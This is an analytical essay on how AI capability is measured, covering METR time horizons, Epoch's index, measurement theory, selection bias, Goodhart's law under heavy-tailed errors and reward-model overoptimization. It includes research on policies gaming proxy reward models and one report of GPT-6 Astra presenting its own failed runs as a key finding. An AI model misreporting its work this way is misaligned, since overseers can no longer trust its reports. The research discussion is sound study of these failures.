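Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were about a fifth as long as 50% horizons, which implies a *β* of about 0.86. At that value, a model with a horizon of one hour should succeed on 80% of 12-minute tasks and 20% of five-hour tasks. The formula also gives it a 99% horizon of about 17 seconds, but that number would be useless. One of the paper's main authors estimates, in a note on its limitations (METR, 2026), that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of lengths. The tasks would also have to be nearly faultless. If design mistakes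 made 2% of them impossible, every model would appear to have a 99% horizon of zero.

A two-hour horizon means that the system succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people two hours. AI agents usually finish such tasks much faster than people do, so the horizon doesn't measure how long the system can work unattended. The success rate is also an average across tasks, and the rate on a single task can be very different. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded on a third, always failed on a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

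The estimates have become less precise as models have improved. METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. In January 2026 it enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and raised the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. METR (2026) reported that this lowered the top of the interval for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. The interval widened again with the next model, Opus 4.6, for which Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives an estimate of about 12 hours and an interval from 5.3 to 66. Since May 2026, METR has warned that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable.

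More long tasks would narrow these intervals but would not settle what the number measures. METR interprets it fairly modestly, as the amount of continuous human labour that a system can replace, half the time, on software and research tasks. Many readers take it as a measure of AI capability in general. Both readings assume that the time a task takes a person indicates how hard it is for an AI system, which is only partly true. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming a straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time. It found that difficulty for AI hardly rose as human time increased from about two to 30 minutes. When OpenAI tested models on paid software jobs, their success showed no correlation with the price of a job, which ought to reflect an engineer's hours. The METR author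 who reports this result says he still doesn't know why.

### The argument over realism

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the metric is almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. METR's tasks are scored automatically, involve no other people or agents, and rarely penalize a single mistake. Kwa and colleagues themselves rated the tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, meant to capture how the tasks differ from difficult real work. On the messier half, no model they tested succeeded more than 30% of the time, and Witkin thinks this should have been the main result.

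The defence is that messiness lowered performance without visibly slowing its growth, since Kwa and colleagues found similar trends in the messier and tidier halves of the tasks. That is reasonable evidence against a plateau, but only for tasks no messier than an automatically scored benchmark can include. The paper leaves open whether progress is slower across the full range of a software engineer's tasks.

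Witkin's other main target is the human completion times. By his count, there were only about three successful attempts per task, many by people from METR's professional network. They earned an hourly rate, which gave them some reason to work slowly, though they also received bonuses for success and speed. When METR gave contractors issues from its own code, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the engineers who maintained it. Measured against those engineers, a five-hour horizon would shrink to between 17 minutes and an hour. METR doesn't really dispute this. It describes its two-hour tasks as what a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours. A horizon is therefore meaningful only if we know whose hours it measures, and most people who quote the figure leave that out.

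METR considers the growth rate the more important result, and an error that multiplies every human time by the same factor wouldn't change it. Witkin replies that the error probably isn't uniform, because specialists would save more time on long tasks than on short ones. That is right in principle, but it has a limited effect on the long-run trend. The human times span a factor of about 10,000, or roughly 13 doublings. If they overstate the longest tasks by a factor of five relative to the shortest, and the error grows smoothly in between, about 11 doublings remain, so a doubling time of seven months would become about eight and a half months.

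*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reached a similar conclusion by carrying the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people shifted the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Stronger people might have attempted the harder tasks, which would bias the trend, and the available data could not rule this out. Claims about a recent acceleration are less well supported than the long-run trend because they rest on fewer doublings and METR has no measured human times for most of its longer tasks.

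Researchers agree less about how far the results extend beyond the suite. METR found similar horizons in mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google released about AI use inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates for the same models were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam estimates a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model on 1 September 2026, compared with internal figures of roughly 12 and nine minutes.

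These ratios are less exact than they look. Naam reconstructed the horizons from Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, rather than using METR measurements, and 26.7 hours is well beyond the range in which METR considers its own measurements reliable. Still, the direction of the difference fits METR's finding that performance dropped substantially when it judged AI work as a whole instead of by automatic tests.

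### Harder to measure

By November 2026, METR had concluded that the capabilities that matter for AI research were improving quickly and getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising coverage in MIT Technology Review, reports that the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

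Part of the difficulty comes from the training methods that have driven progress. As the METR author noted in January, developers can use any automatically gradable task for reinforcement learning. An automatically graded test therefore has to be more realistic than the developers' own training tasks to avoid overstating real performance, and such a test is hard to build. Tasks that people must judge avoid some of this problem and are closer to the quantity of interest, but judging them takes expert time. Changing the mix of tasks also makes it less clear whether old and new scores are comparable.

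*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested six models on five categories of tasks that Epoch AI's employees do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Epoch judged the results against the standards it expects of employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely automate the task. In October 2026 the highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average.

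The models scored 65%, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back their work on every task if an employee had submitted it. The score did not mean that they had done 65% of the job, because they did better on clearly defined work and some of the criteria they met were probably the easy ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra capped answer length so low that 22% of the runs returned nothing, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

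Epoch tested a newer group of models the following month. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the employee standard, including the two in the title, which led Epoch's index at the time. The 65% figure is for their predecessors.

The October result supports the index's predictive validity more than it first appears to. The two models that did best on staff work were also the top two on the index, although the index could not have shown how far they were from being able to do the job. The evidence comes from one small organisation, and Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it at the first attempt. Removing tasks that models have mastered keeps a test informative but also holds the average down, so the score understates progress over time.

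### Order and distance

*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that existing metrics can show that one AI system is more capable than another but not by how much. Lewis separates two links, one from the score to what the test measures and one from there to what people care about. If both links are positive but loose, a higher score is still some evidence of greater capability. Someone who gets six out of ten on a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than someone who gets four, but it would be absurd to call them 50% better.

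A claim about how far apart two things are requires an interval scale, on which equal steps always represent equal amounts, as degrees Celsius do for temperature. A claim that one thing is twice another also requires a true zero. Time in hours has both properties, but capability doesn't have them just because its metric is in hours. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours and Opus 4.6 about 12. If capability were proportional to the horizon, the step between those two models would exceed all the progress in AI before it. On a logarithmic scale, the same step is about one and a quarter doublings, which looks ordinary. Fithian's results raise doubts about the logarithmic scale too, since going from three to 30 minutes was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

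The Epoch index has a subtler version of the problem. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the difference between the model's capability *C* and the benchmark's difficulty *D*:

$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(\alpha\,(C-D)\big), \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

The number *α* measures how sharply the benchmark separates models. With *α* = 1, a score of 27% puts a model one unit below the benchmark, 50% puts it level, and 88% puts it two units above. The step from 50% to 88% is therefore twice as large as the step from 27% to 50%, but on a straight line it would be only about 1.65 times as large. The distances depend on the choice of curve, and several curves often fit benchmark data about equally well.

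Lewis concedes that this hardly changes the broad picture, since the index correlates at about 0.97 with a plain ranking of the models. The more serious worry is that designers set the difficulty of new benchmarks to suit the models they expect to test, so changes in the benchmarks can look like changes in the pace of AI progress. Both the Epoch index and METR's time horizons show an apparent acceleration in 2024. Lewis suggests that a shared artefact might explain it, in which case the two metrics would not corroborate each other.

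Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who has written a book on benchmarks, is more hopeful about them. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he considers them fundamentally broken but fixable, and has studied why they drove progress despite their faults. His work attributes much of this to models keeping their rankings even when their scores change. When Recht and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for ImageNet, the image-recognition benchmark, the models' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but their order stayed almost the same. Language models vary much more in their training, so Hardt and colleagues want to give them equal practice before ranking them.

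Sometimes AI systems cannot even be ranked by capability. Perrier draws on the representational theory of measurement, in which measuring means assigning numbers so that relations among the numbers match relations among the things measured. Ranking AI systems by capability therefore requires that, of any two systems, at least one be at least as capable as the other. This may not be true of two systems that Lee compares in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the overall Epoch index and Fable 5.1 scored 164. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 by 164 to 167 in software engineering. If "at least as capable" means at least as good in both fields, neither system is at least as capable as the other, and no single number can represent the relation. The overall index ranks them only because it gives the two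 fields particular weights.

Realists about measurement would say that there is still a real quantity for the index to measure. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, hold that a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. The main evidence for a single underlying capability in AI is that models which do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, much as people do on mental tests. But larger models trained on more data could improve at many separate skills at once, which would produce the same correlations without any such capability. Perrier, by contrast with the realists, leans towards the view that what counts as capability depends on the measurements and scales people choose. Lewis leaves open whether to talk less about "AI capability" or to wait for a theory that does for intelligence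 what thermodynamics did for temperature.

For a realist, the proxy gap in a capability score is an error of definite but unknown size. On Perrier's view, its size depends partly on what people decide to mean by capability. Someone with a particular decision to make can sometimes avoid this dispute by checking a hidden fact instead of measuring the construct. For example, Epoch could hand over some of its chart-making to Fable 5.1 without knowing how capable the model was, because its staff could look at the charts and judge whether they were acceptable.

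## Gaps that come from picking the highest scores

Epoch's staff could check an AI system's charts because there were only a few. A company choosing among a hundred models can rarely examine each one that closely, so it gives them all a test and takes the model with the highest score. Choosing this way is enough to produce a proxy gap, even if the test is fair to every model and nobody tries to game it.

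### Why the top score overstates the target

Suppose the target *G* is the percentage of its customers' questions that a model would answer correctly, and the metric *M* is the percentage it gets right on a test of about 270 of them. Which questions happen to come up adds an error *ξ*:

$$M = G + \xi.$$

Assume that *G* varies between models along a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean *μ* and variance *σ*<sub>G</sub>², and that the error is also normal, with mean zero and variance *σ*<sub>ξ</sub>², and independent of *G*. A model with score *m* and target *g* must have had an error of *m* − *g*, so the probability density of that combination is proportional to

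$$\exp\!\left[-\frac{(g-\mu)^2}{2\sigma_G^2}-\frac{(m-g)^2}{2\sigma_\xi^2}\right].$$

For a fixed score this is another bell curve in *g*, and its mean is at its peak. Setting the derivative of the exponent to zero gives (*g* − *μ*)/*σ*<sub>G</sub>² = (*m* − *g*)/*σ*<sub>ξ</sub>², and therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M=m] = \mu + k\,(m-\mu), \qquad k=\frac{\sigma_G^2}{\sigma_G^2+\sigma_\xi^2}.$$

The best guess about the target is the score shrunk towards the mean. The shrinkage factor *k* is the square of the correlation between metric and target.

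Suppose the models' true accuracies average 60%, with a standard deviation of 4 points, and the error in their scores has a standard deviation of 3 points, which is about right for 270 questions. Then *k* = 16/(16 + 9) = 0.64. A model that scores 70% will on average answer 66.4% of customers' questions correctly, so the expected gap is 3.6 points.

The gap grows with the number of candidates. The best of ten models will score about 67.7% on average and deliver 64.9%. The best of a hundred will score 72.5% and deliver 68.0%, and the best of a thousand will score 76.2% and deliver 70.4%. The gap roughly doubles, from 2.8 points to 5.8, but the company still gets a better model each time it widens the search. Manheim and Garrabrant list this as the regressional effect. In the normal case, it makes the winning score too high as a forecast, but choosing the model with the highest score is still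 the right decision.

### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave a name to the disappointment that follows from choosing the option with the highest estimated value. It doesn't depend on bell curves. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) has a proof that takes one line. Let *b* be the option that is truly best and *c* the one with the highest estimate. Then

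$$G_c - M_c \;\le\; G_c - M_b \;\le\; G_b - M_b.$$

The first step holds because *c* has the highest estimate, and the second because *b* has the highest true value. If the estimates are unbiased, the right-hand side averages zero, so the chooser's surprise, on the left-hand side, averages zero or less. This average is negative whenever the chooser might choose wrongly.

In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average. This expected disappointment rises to about 2 with 30 such options, according to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. Real differences between the options reduce the disappointment, though by less than Smith and Winkler first reported.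 When the true values are one standard deviation apart, their 2007 correction raises it from 0.22 to 0.54. At three standard deviations apart, it is only 0.07, because the best option nearly always has the highest estimate.

The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse is an over-optimistic estimate, not a bad decision. That is true if every estimate is equally reliable, but if some are noisier than others, picking the highest also leads to worse choices. Suppose a second model scores 72% on a test of only 38 questions, with an error standard deviation of about 8 points. Its shrinkage factor is 16/80 = 0.2, so its expected target is 62.4%, below the 66.4% of the model that scored 70% on the longer test.

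Smith and Winkler propose doing this shrinking before choosing. The chooser starts with a prior (a distribution for the true values before any testing), uses Bayes' rule to combine it with each estimate, and picks the option with the highest resulting mean. The average disappointment is then zero if the prior is right. The chooser has to know the mean and spread of the true values and the size of the error in each estimate. If the company in the example believed models average 65% when they really average 60%, it would expect 68.2% from the model that scored 70%, and half of the original gap would remain.

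Data can supply part of this knowledge. Notes for a Stanford statistics course, *STATS 50 Regression to the mean*, apply the James–Stein estimate to athletes whose abilities vary around a common mean. For *n* candidates with a known error variance, it replaces *k* with

$$1-\frac{(n-2)\,\sigma_\xi^2}{\sum_i (M_i-\mu)^2}.$$

A hundred models whose scores have a variance of 25 would give 1 − (98 × 9)/2,500, or about 0.65, close to the true 0.64. The error variance, 9 here, still has to be estimated separately, usually from repeated tests.

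A simpler remedy is to pick the winner with one test and estimate its performance with another. The winner's score on the second test isn't inflated by its luck on the first. But this removes only errors that vary between tests, so a reward model's constant bias towards long answers remains. Estimating that part of the gap requires comparing the scores with gold labels, which are expensive judgements that stand in for the target.

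### Tails decide how bad selection gets

In the normal model, harder selection always improves the target, but this result depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. If errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are far more common than under a bell curve, the highest scores may belong to candidates that are no better than average.

A high score can come from a large error, or from a target value one unit higher and an error one unit smaller. How strongly the score supports the second explanation depends on how the errors are distributed. With normal errors of standard deviation 1, an error of 4 is about 90 times as probable as an error of 5, and an error of 9 is about 13,000 times as probable as an error of 10, so higher scores are stronger evidence for the higher target value. With exponential errors of mean 1, the ratio is always about 2.7. With power-law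 errors whose density falls as *x*<sup>−3.5</sup>, the ratio is 2.2 for 4 against 5, 1.4 for 9 against 10, and 1.04 for 99 against 100, so an extreme score is almost no evidence about the target.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove that if the target is bounded and the error is independent, this ratio determines how the average target of the selected candidates behaves as selection gets stricter. If the ratio grows without limit, the average target approaches its maximum. If the ratio levels off above 1, the average target plateaus. If the ratio falls to 1, the average target returns to the average for the whole population.

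The table shows the three outcomes for a target spread evenly between 0 and 1. The normal error has a standard deviation of 0.1, the exponential error has a mean of 0.1, and the power-law error has a minimum of 0.1 and the same exponent of 3.5. The metric's correlation with the target is about 0.94 in the first two cases and 0.89 in the third.

| Share selected | Average target, normal error | Average target, exponential error | Average target, power-law error |
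|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Top 10% | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Top 1% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| Top 0.01% | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.55 |

Someone who had only ever selected the top 10% would see almost no difference between the three metrics.

The largest error also grows much faster with the number of candidates when tails are heavy. For power-law gains with tail exponent *a*, *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) derives a median of roughly (*K*/ln 2)<sup>1/*a*</sup> times the smallest possible gain for the largest of *K* draws. In the table's third case, *a* is 2.5, so the largest error among a thousand candidates is typically about 1.8, nearly twice the target's entire range, compared with about 0.3 for the normal error.

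### El-Mhamdi and Hoang's cases

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) derives how Goodhart's law depends on the tail of the error. It measures the correlation between the metric *M* and the target *G* among only the top share *α* of scores, written *ρ*<sub>α</sub>. When the error is independent of the target, the correlation over all candidates is *ρ* = 1/√(1 + *ε*²), where the noise-to-signal ratio *ε* is the standard deviation of the error divided by that of the target.

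When both target and error are normal, the correlation among the top scorers fades to zero, but very slowly. For very small *α* it behaves roughly like

$$\rho_\alpha \approx \frac{1}{\varepsilon\sqrt{2\ln(1/\alpha)}}.$$

If the overall correlation between a proxy and its target is 0.9, it is about 0.54 within the top 1% of proxy scores and still 0.36 within the top one in a million. Much of the early drop happens because the top scorers have similar scores, so differences in score account for less of the variation in the target. The target's average value keeps rising as the selection gets stricter.

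The second case has exponential errors and a target between 0 and 1. Once the threshold *m* is above 1, every candidate needs some error to pass it, and a candidate with target *g* passes with probability

$$P(\xi \ge m-g) = e^{-\lambda(m-g)} = e^{-\lambda m}\,e^{\lambda g},$$

where 1/*λ* is the mean error. Raising *m* cuts everyone's chance by the same factor, so the mix of targets among those who pass stays exactly as it was. The correlation is zero and the target stops improving. How good the plateau is depends on the size of the errors. It is 0.90 if the mean error is 0.1, but only 0.58, barely better than choosing at random, if the mean error is 1.

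With power-law errors the correlation turns negative. If the density of the error falls as *x*<sup>−β</sup>, an error that has to exceed some value will on average exceed it by an amount proportional to that value. Candidates with target *g* that pass a high threshold *m* therefore have an average score of

$$m+\frac{m-g}{\beta-2},$$

which is higher for lower *g*. With *β* = 3.5 and a threshold of 3, candidates with a target of 0 score 5 on average, and those with a target of 1 score only 4.3. The worst candidates needed the largest errors to pass, so they overshoot by the most. Even so, a good candidate remains more likely than a bad one to pass at all, which is why the average target falls back towards 0.5 and not below it.

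Heavy-tailed errors do no harm if the target has an even heavier tail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that the correlation between score and target among the top scorers then approaches 1, because an extreme score most probably comes from an extreme target. If the error has the heavier tail, the correlation eventually turns negative, but this can require very strict selection. In one of their examples, it happens only when about one candidate in four million is selected.

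They also tried a log-normal error, whose logarithm is normally distributed. In their numerical calculations, the target rose, fell, and then rose again to a new high, but they doubted that the numbers were reliable and could not prove the pattern. Gui and colleagues' theorem covers this case and implies that any second rise must be temporary.

### Weak, strong and benign effects

El-Mhamdi and Hoang call a Goodhart effect weak when pushing the metric further is useless for the target, and strong when it is harmful. A follow-up paper, *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025), instead defines the categories by where the average target value ends up. The effect is benign if the correlation between metric and target falls to zero but the average target value still approaches its maximum, weak if that average stays below its maximum, and strong if it falls to its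 minimum.

The normal case is therefore benign, and the exponential case is weak under both sets of definitions. The power-law case with a bounded target is strong in the 2024 sense, because selecting harder lowers the target, but only weak in the 2025 sense, because the target returns to its average rather than its minimum. People in machine learning also use the "strong version" of Goodhart's law in a third sense, to mean that optimisation leaves the target worse than no optimisation would.

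None of the three cases is strong in that third sense, and no case with independent errors can be. If the error doesn't depend on the target, a candidate with a higher target value is at least as likely to pass any threshold as one with a lower value. The selected group therefore can't have a lower average target value than the population it came from, whatever the shape of the tail. Heavy tails alone can remove all the benefit of selection, but they can't make it worse than choosing at random.

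### A rule of thumb and its limits

El-Mhamdi and Hoang warn that, in the power-law case, trouble starts when the selected share is roughly as small as *ε*. Since *ε* = √(*ρ*<sup>−2</sup> − 1), the overall correlation limits how selective one can safely be. By their figures, the narrowest safe selection is the top 49% at a correlation of 0.9 and the top 14% at a correlation of 0.99. Selecting the top 1% safely would take a correlation of about 0.99995, which few metrics in AI or elsewhere come close to.

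The rule does not apply when errors are normally distributed. With a correlation of 0.9, the top 49% of scorers average about 0.73 standard deviations above the mean on the target, while the top 1% average 2.4. Following the rule would give up most of the benefit of selection without avoiding any danger.

The rule is also rough where errors do follow a power law. In the table's third column, *ε* is about 0.52, so the rule implies stopping at the top 52%, but the average target keeps rising until about the top 10%. The underlying theorem describes the limit as *ε* becomes very small, and a correlation of 0.9 is far from that limit. The rule is best read as a warning that a high correlation over all candidates does not make extreme selection safe.

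### When the error depends on the target

Independence is a strong assumption. For example, a reward model may score good answers accurately but bad ones erratically, because its training data included fewer kinds of bad answer.

Majka and El-Mhamdi drop the assumption in two settings. In the first, target and error are jointly normal with covariance *c*. When the threshold *m* is high, the average target of those who pass is approximately

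$$\frac{\sigma_G^2+c}{\sigma_G^2+\sigma_\xi^2+2c}\;m,$$

measured from the mean. With *c* = 0 this is the shrinkage factor again. They assume that the target varies more than the error does, which guarantees that the coefficient is positive, and they conclude that dependence leaves the effect benign. With the variances of 16 and 9 from the first example, a covariance of +4 lowers the coefficient from 0.64 to 0.61, and a covariance of −4 raises it to 0.71. That comparison holds the score fixed. If the company instead selects a fixed share of models, positive covariance gives it better ones, since scores then spread out more and the threshold is higher.

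In the second setting, the target is exponential with mean 1, and low targets tend to come with large errors. The errors over the whole population follow a power law, where *η* is the smallest possible error and a larger *b* means a lighter tail. As the threshold *m* rises, the average target of the candidates who pass falls as (*η*/*m*)<sup>*b*−1</sup>. With *η* = 1 and a threshold of 100, this average is about 0.0001 for *b* = 3 and 0.000001 for *b* = 4. The effect is strong, and, surprisingly, the average falls faster when the tail is lighter. But a lighter tail also makes a threshold of 100 much harder to pass. When the same very small share of candidates is selected, the average target is about the same for every *b*.

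In the earlier paper, El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed an even worse example, in which the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of the target, but have thicker tails where the target is worse. The average target of the selected candidates then falls without limit. Checking only the mean and variance of the errors would not reveal the problem.

Light tails also don't guarantee safety when errors depend on the target. Majka and El-Mhamdi's benign result requires target and error to be jointly normal, which makes the spread of the error the same at every level of the target. Gui and colleagues let the spread vary. If errors are normal but have the widest spread for the worst candidates, the highest scores eventually come from those candidates, and selection does worse than random choice. In simulations, 512 candidates were enough for this to happen in the most severe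 case. In one of the cases where the target declined, the metric still had a rank accuracy of 0.83, a respectable score on a common measure.

### What data can show about the tail

The main objection to using any of this in practice is that people rarely know the shape of the tail, which El-Mhamdi and Hoang themselves list as an open problem. Plotting the distribution of *M* − *G* requires knowing *G* for a sample of candidates large enough to include the rare errors that matter. The sample would also have to show whether the errors depend on the target. Such samples are often biased.

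Gui and colleagues make the difficulty precise. Suppose two metrics behave identically except in the top fraction *δ* of scores. When someone picks the best of *N* candidates, the average results differ by at most

$$1-(1-\delta)^N \;\le\; N\delta$$

of the target's full range. A fault confined to the top 0.1% of scores can therefore change the result by at most 1% of the range when *N* is 10, but by up to 63% when *N* is 1,000. No test on a pool of candidates can show that selection stays safe for larger pools.

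Within the range of the pool, labelled data are more useful. Gui and colleagues compare the average correctness of the top-scoring answers with that of all answers to the same question. If the top scorers are worse than average, picking them is a mistake, whatever the theoretical tail looks like. They applied this check to public data with 32 answers per question, covering 13 reward models and five kinds of task. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the top eighth of answers were no worse than average. The other six all involved writing code. On code, picking the answer that the reward model Starling-7B scored highest reduced the share of correct programs by 16.5 percentage points compared with picking at random.

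Independent errors cannot produce a result worse than random, so heavy tails can't be the whole explanation in that case. The reward model's errors must have depended on whether the programs were correct.

A measure of how far the top scores spread out, which uses only the scores themselves, predicted such failures worse than guessing would. The check against correct answers predicted them very well. Ordinary rank accuracy did about as well as that check, so developers who have only this overall figure can still use it to help predict failures. But rank accuracy doesn't show how many candidates are too many. Another reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, gave the best results when it picked the better of two programs. When it picked the best of 32, the share of correct programs was 5.9 percentage points lower.

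## Gaps that appear outside the range where the metric was tested

A reward model that picks the best of 32 programs can only choose among programs the policy already writes. But once training leads the policy to write kinds of answers that nobody rated, the reward model's scores can be badly wrong, even if they were perfect on everything the developers checked.

Suppose people approve of 40% of a model's 100-word answers, 50% of its 200-word answers and 60% of its 300-word answers. Approval peaks at 70% for 400 words, then drops ten points for every further hundred. The model currently writes between 100 and 300 words, so the developer collects ratings for those lengths and fits a straight line, which matches them exactly. Training the model to maximize predicted approval makes its answers longer. At 700 words the line predicts 100% approval, but actual approval is 40%.

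This gap isn't caused by chance, so the remedies for selection error don't fix it. Testing a winner again can expose a lucky score, but collecting more ratings for answers of 100 to 300 words would give the same line. The extra data would make the developer more confident in the line without showing where it stops holding. Finding that out requires ratings for longer answers, such as ones of 700 words.

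### A model in place of the raters

Measuring such a gap for human approval takes many ratings, because the effects are small and must be measured at many levels of optimisation. To avoid collecting so many human ratings, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They generated 100,000 pairs of answers from a GPT-3 policy and labelled the answer with the higher gold score in each pair as preferred. After setting aside a tenth of the pairs for testing, they trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised against each proxy and measured the gold score of the result.

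They did this by best-of-*n* selection, with *n* up to 60,000, and by reinforcement learning. Under both methods the gold score rose, peaked and fell while the proxy score went on climbing. With *d* for the square root of the KL divergence between the original and the optimised policy, two formulas fitted the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

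Each method has its own *α* and *β*. Roughly, *α* sets how fast the gold score rises, and *β* sets how strongly further optimisation lowers it. Gao and his co-authors chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000, about 10 nats.

Setting the derivatives to zero gives the peaks:

$$d_{\text{best-of-}n} = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad d_{\text{RL}} = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}.$$

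With *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.25 for best-of-*n* (round numbers for illustration, not fitted values), the gold score peaks at *d* = 2, which is 4 nats, or about the best of 150 answers. The gain is 1 at the peak and falls to zero by *d* = 4, or 16 nats. For reinforcement learning with *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.4, the gold score peaks at *d* ≈ 4.5, or 20 nats, with a gain of about 1.8.

The exponential makes the reinforcement learning peak much harder to locate in advance. If *β* turned out a fifth smaller than expected, the best-of-*n* peak would move from 4 nats to about 6, but the reinforcement learning peak would move from 20 nats to 70. A developer using the formula to decide when to stop would need a very good fit.

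Larger proxies had a smaller *β*. More comparisons also helped, although below about 2,000 of them the proxies did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times brought no improvement, but training on four times as many different comparisons did. More data of the same kind can therefore shrink the gap by improving what the reward model learns, but the developer still can't use it to measure how much of the gap is left.

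Gao and colleagues interpret *α* as partly reflecting regressional error, which comes from selecting on noise, and *β* as mostly reflecting extremal error, which comes from leaving the tested range. The fall in the target rules out independent, normally distributed errors, under which the target would keep rising. But they didn't test the extremal interpretation directly, and the two kinds of error are hard to separate for best-of-*n*. The best of 60,000 answers comes from the same policy that supplied the training comparisons, but perhaps only three of the 180,000 answers in 90,000 comparisons would be as extreme.

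### The gold score is a proxy too

One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten answers, the one with the highest proxy score was a sponge, which had a gold score of 0.48. Among 100 answers, it was a passage about a tornado, which had a far higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. These two results illustrate the rise and fall, but among 30,000 answers the one with the highest proxy score was a pothole, whose gold score of 0.55 was higher than the sponge's.

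Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment measures only the gap between the proxy and the gold model, not any gap between the gold model and what people want. They also warn that reward models may resemble each other too much for the results to apply to human raters. If the proxy and gold models share a mistake, the measured gap will be too small.

The newer experiments still use models as the gold standard, though different ones. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained creative-writing policies with "judges", language models that read two stories and name the better one. Some judges gave a verdict at once, and others wrote out their reasoning first. The reasoning judges agreed with the 32-billion-parameter gold model more often on a fixed set of human-written stories. Yet in seven of eight matched settings, the policy trained by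 the judge that answered at once reached the higher gold rating.

Checking the judges on old data therefore picked the wrong one most of the time. It also misranked versions of the same judge. One that agreed with the gold model on 79.2% of pairs trained a better policy than a later version that agreed on 82.3%. Gao and colleagues, by contrast, had found weak evidence that proxies with equal test losses hold up equally well. But they varied only the proxy's size and the amount of data, whereas the two kinds of judge differed in both training method and format. Because the training methods differed, the reasoning itself may not be the cause.

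The gold model's preferences may not closely match readers' preferences. It agreed with Reddit users' votes on 79% of held-out pairs of human-written stories, but nobody checked it against people's judgments of policy-generated stories. Raychev and colleagues had another model compare 80 pairs of the policy-generated stories, and it preferred the apparent winner in only 42. One highly rated policy began 94% of its stories with the same line.

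### More data, and data from the new range

Collecting more ratings of the old kind seems to bring only slow gains. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured these gains with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score that each could reach by best-of-*n*, with *n* up to 8,192. The peak grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, *M*. If that holds, raising the peak again by as much as it rose between 600 and 300,000 comparisons would take about 1.2 billion. For the smallest proxy, ln *M* fits almost as well, which would put the figure at 150 million.

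Their explanation treats answers as independent draws from a bell curve of gold scores with standard deviation *σ*. If *K* is the KL divergence and *p* is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt, the expected gain is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

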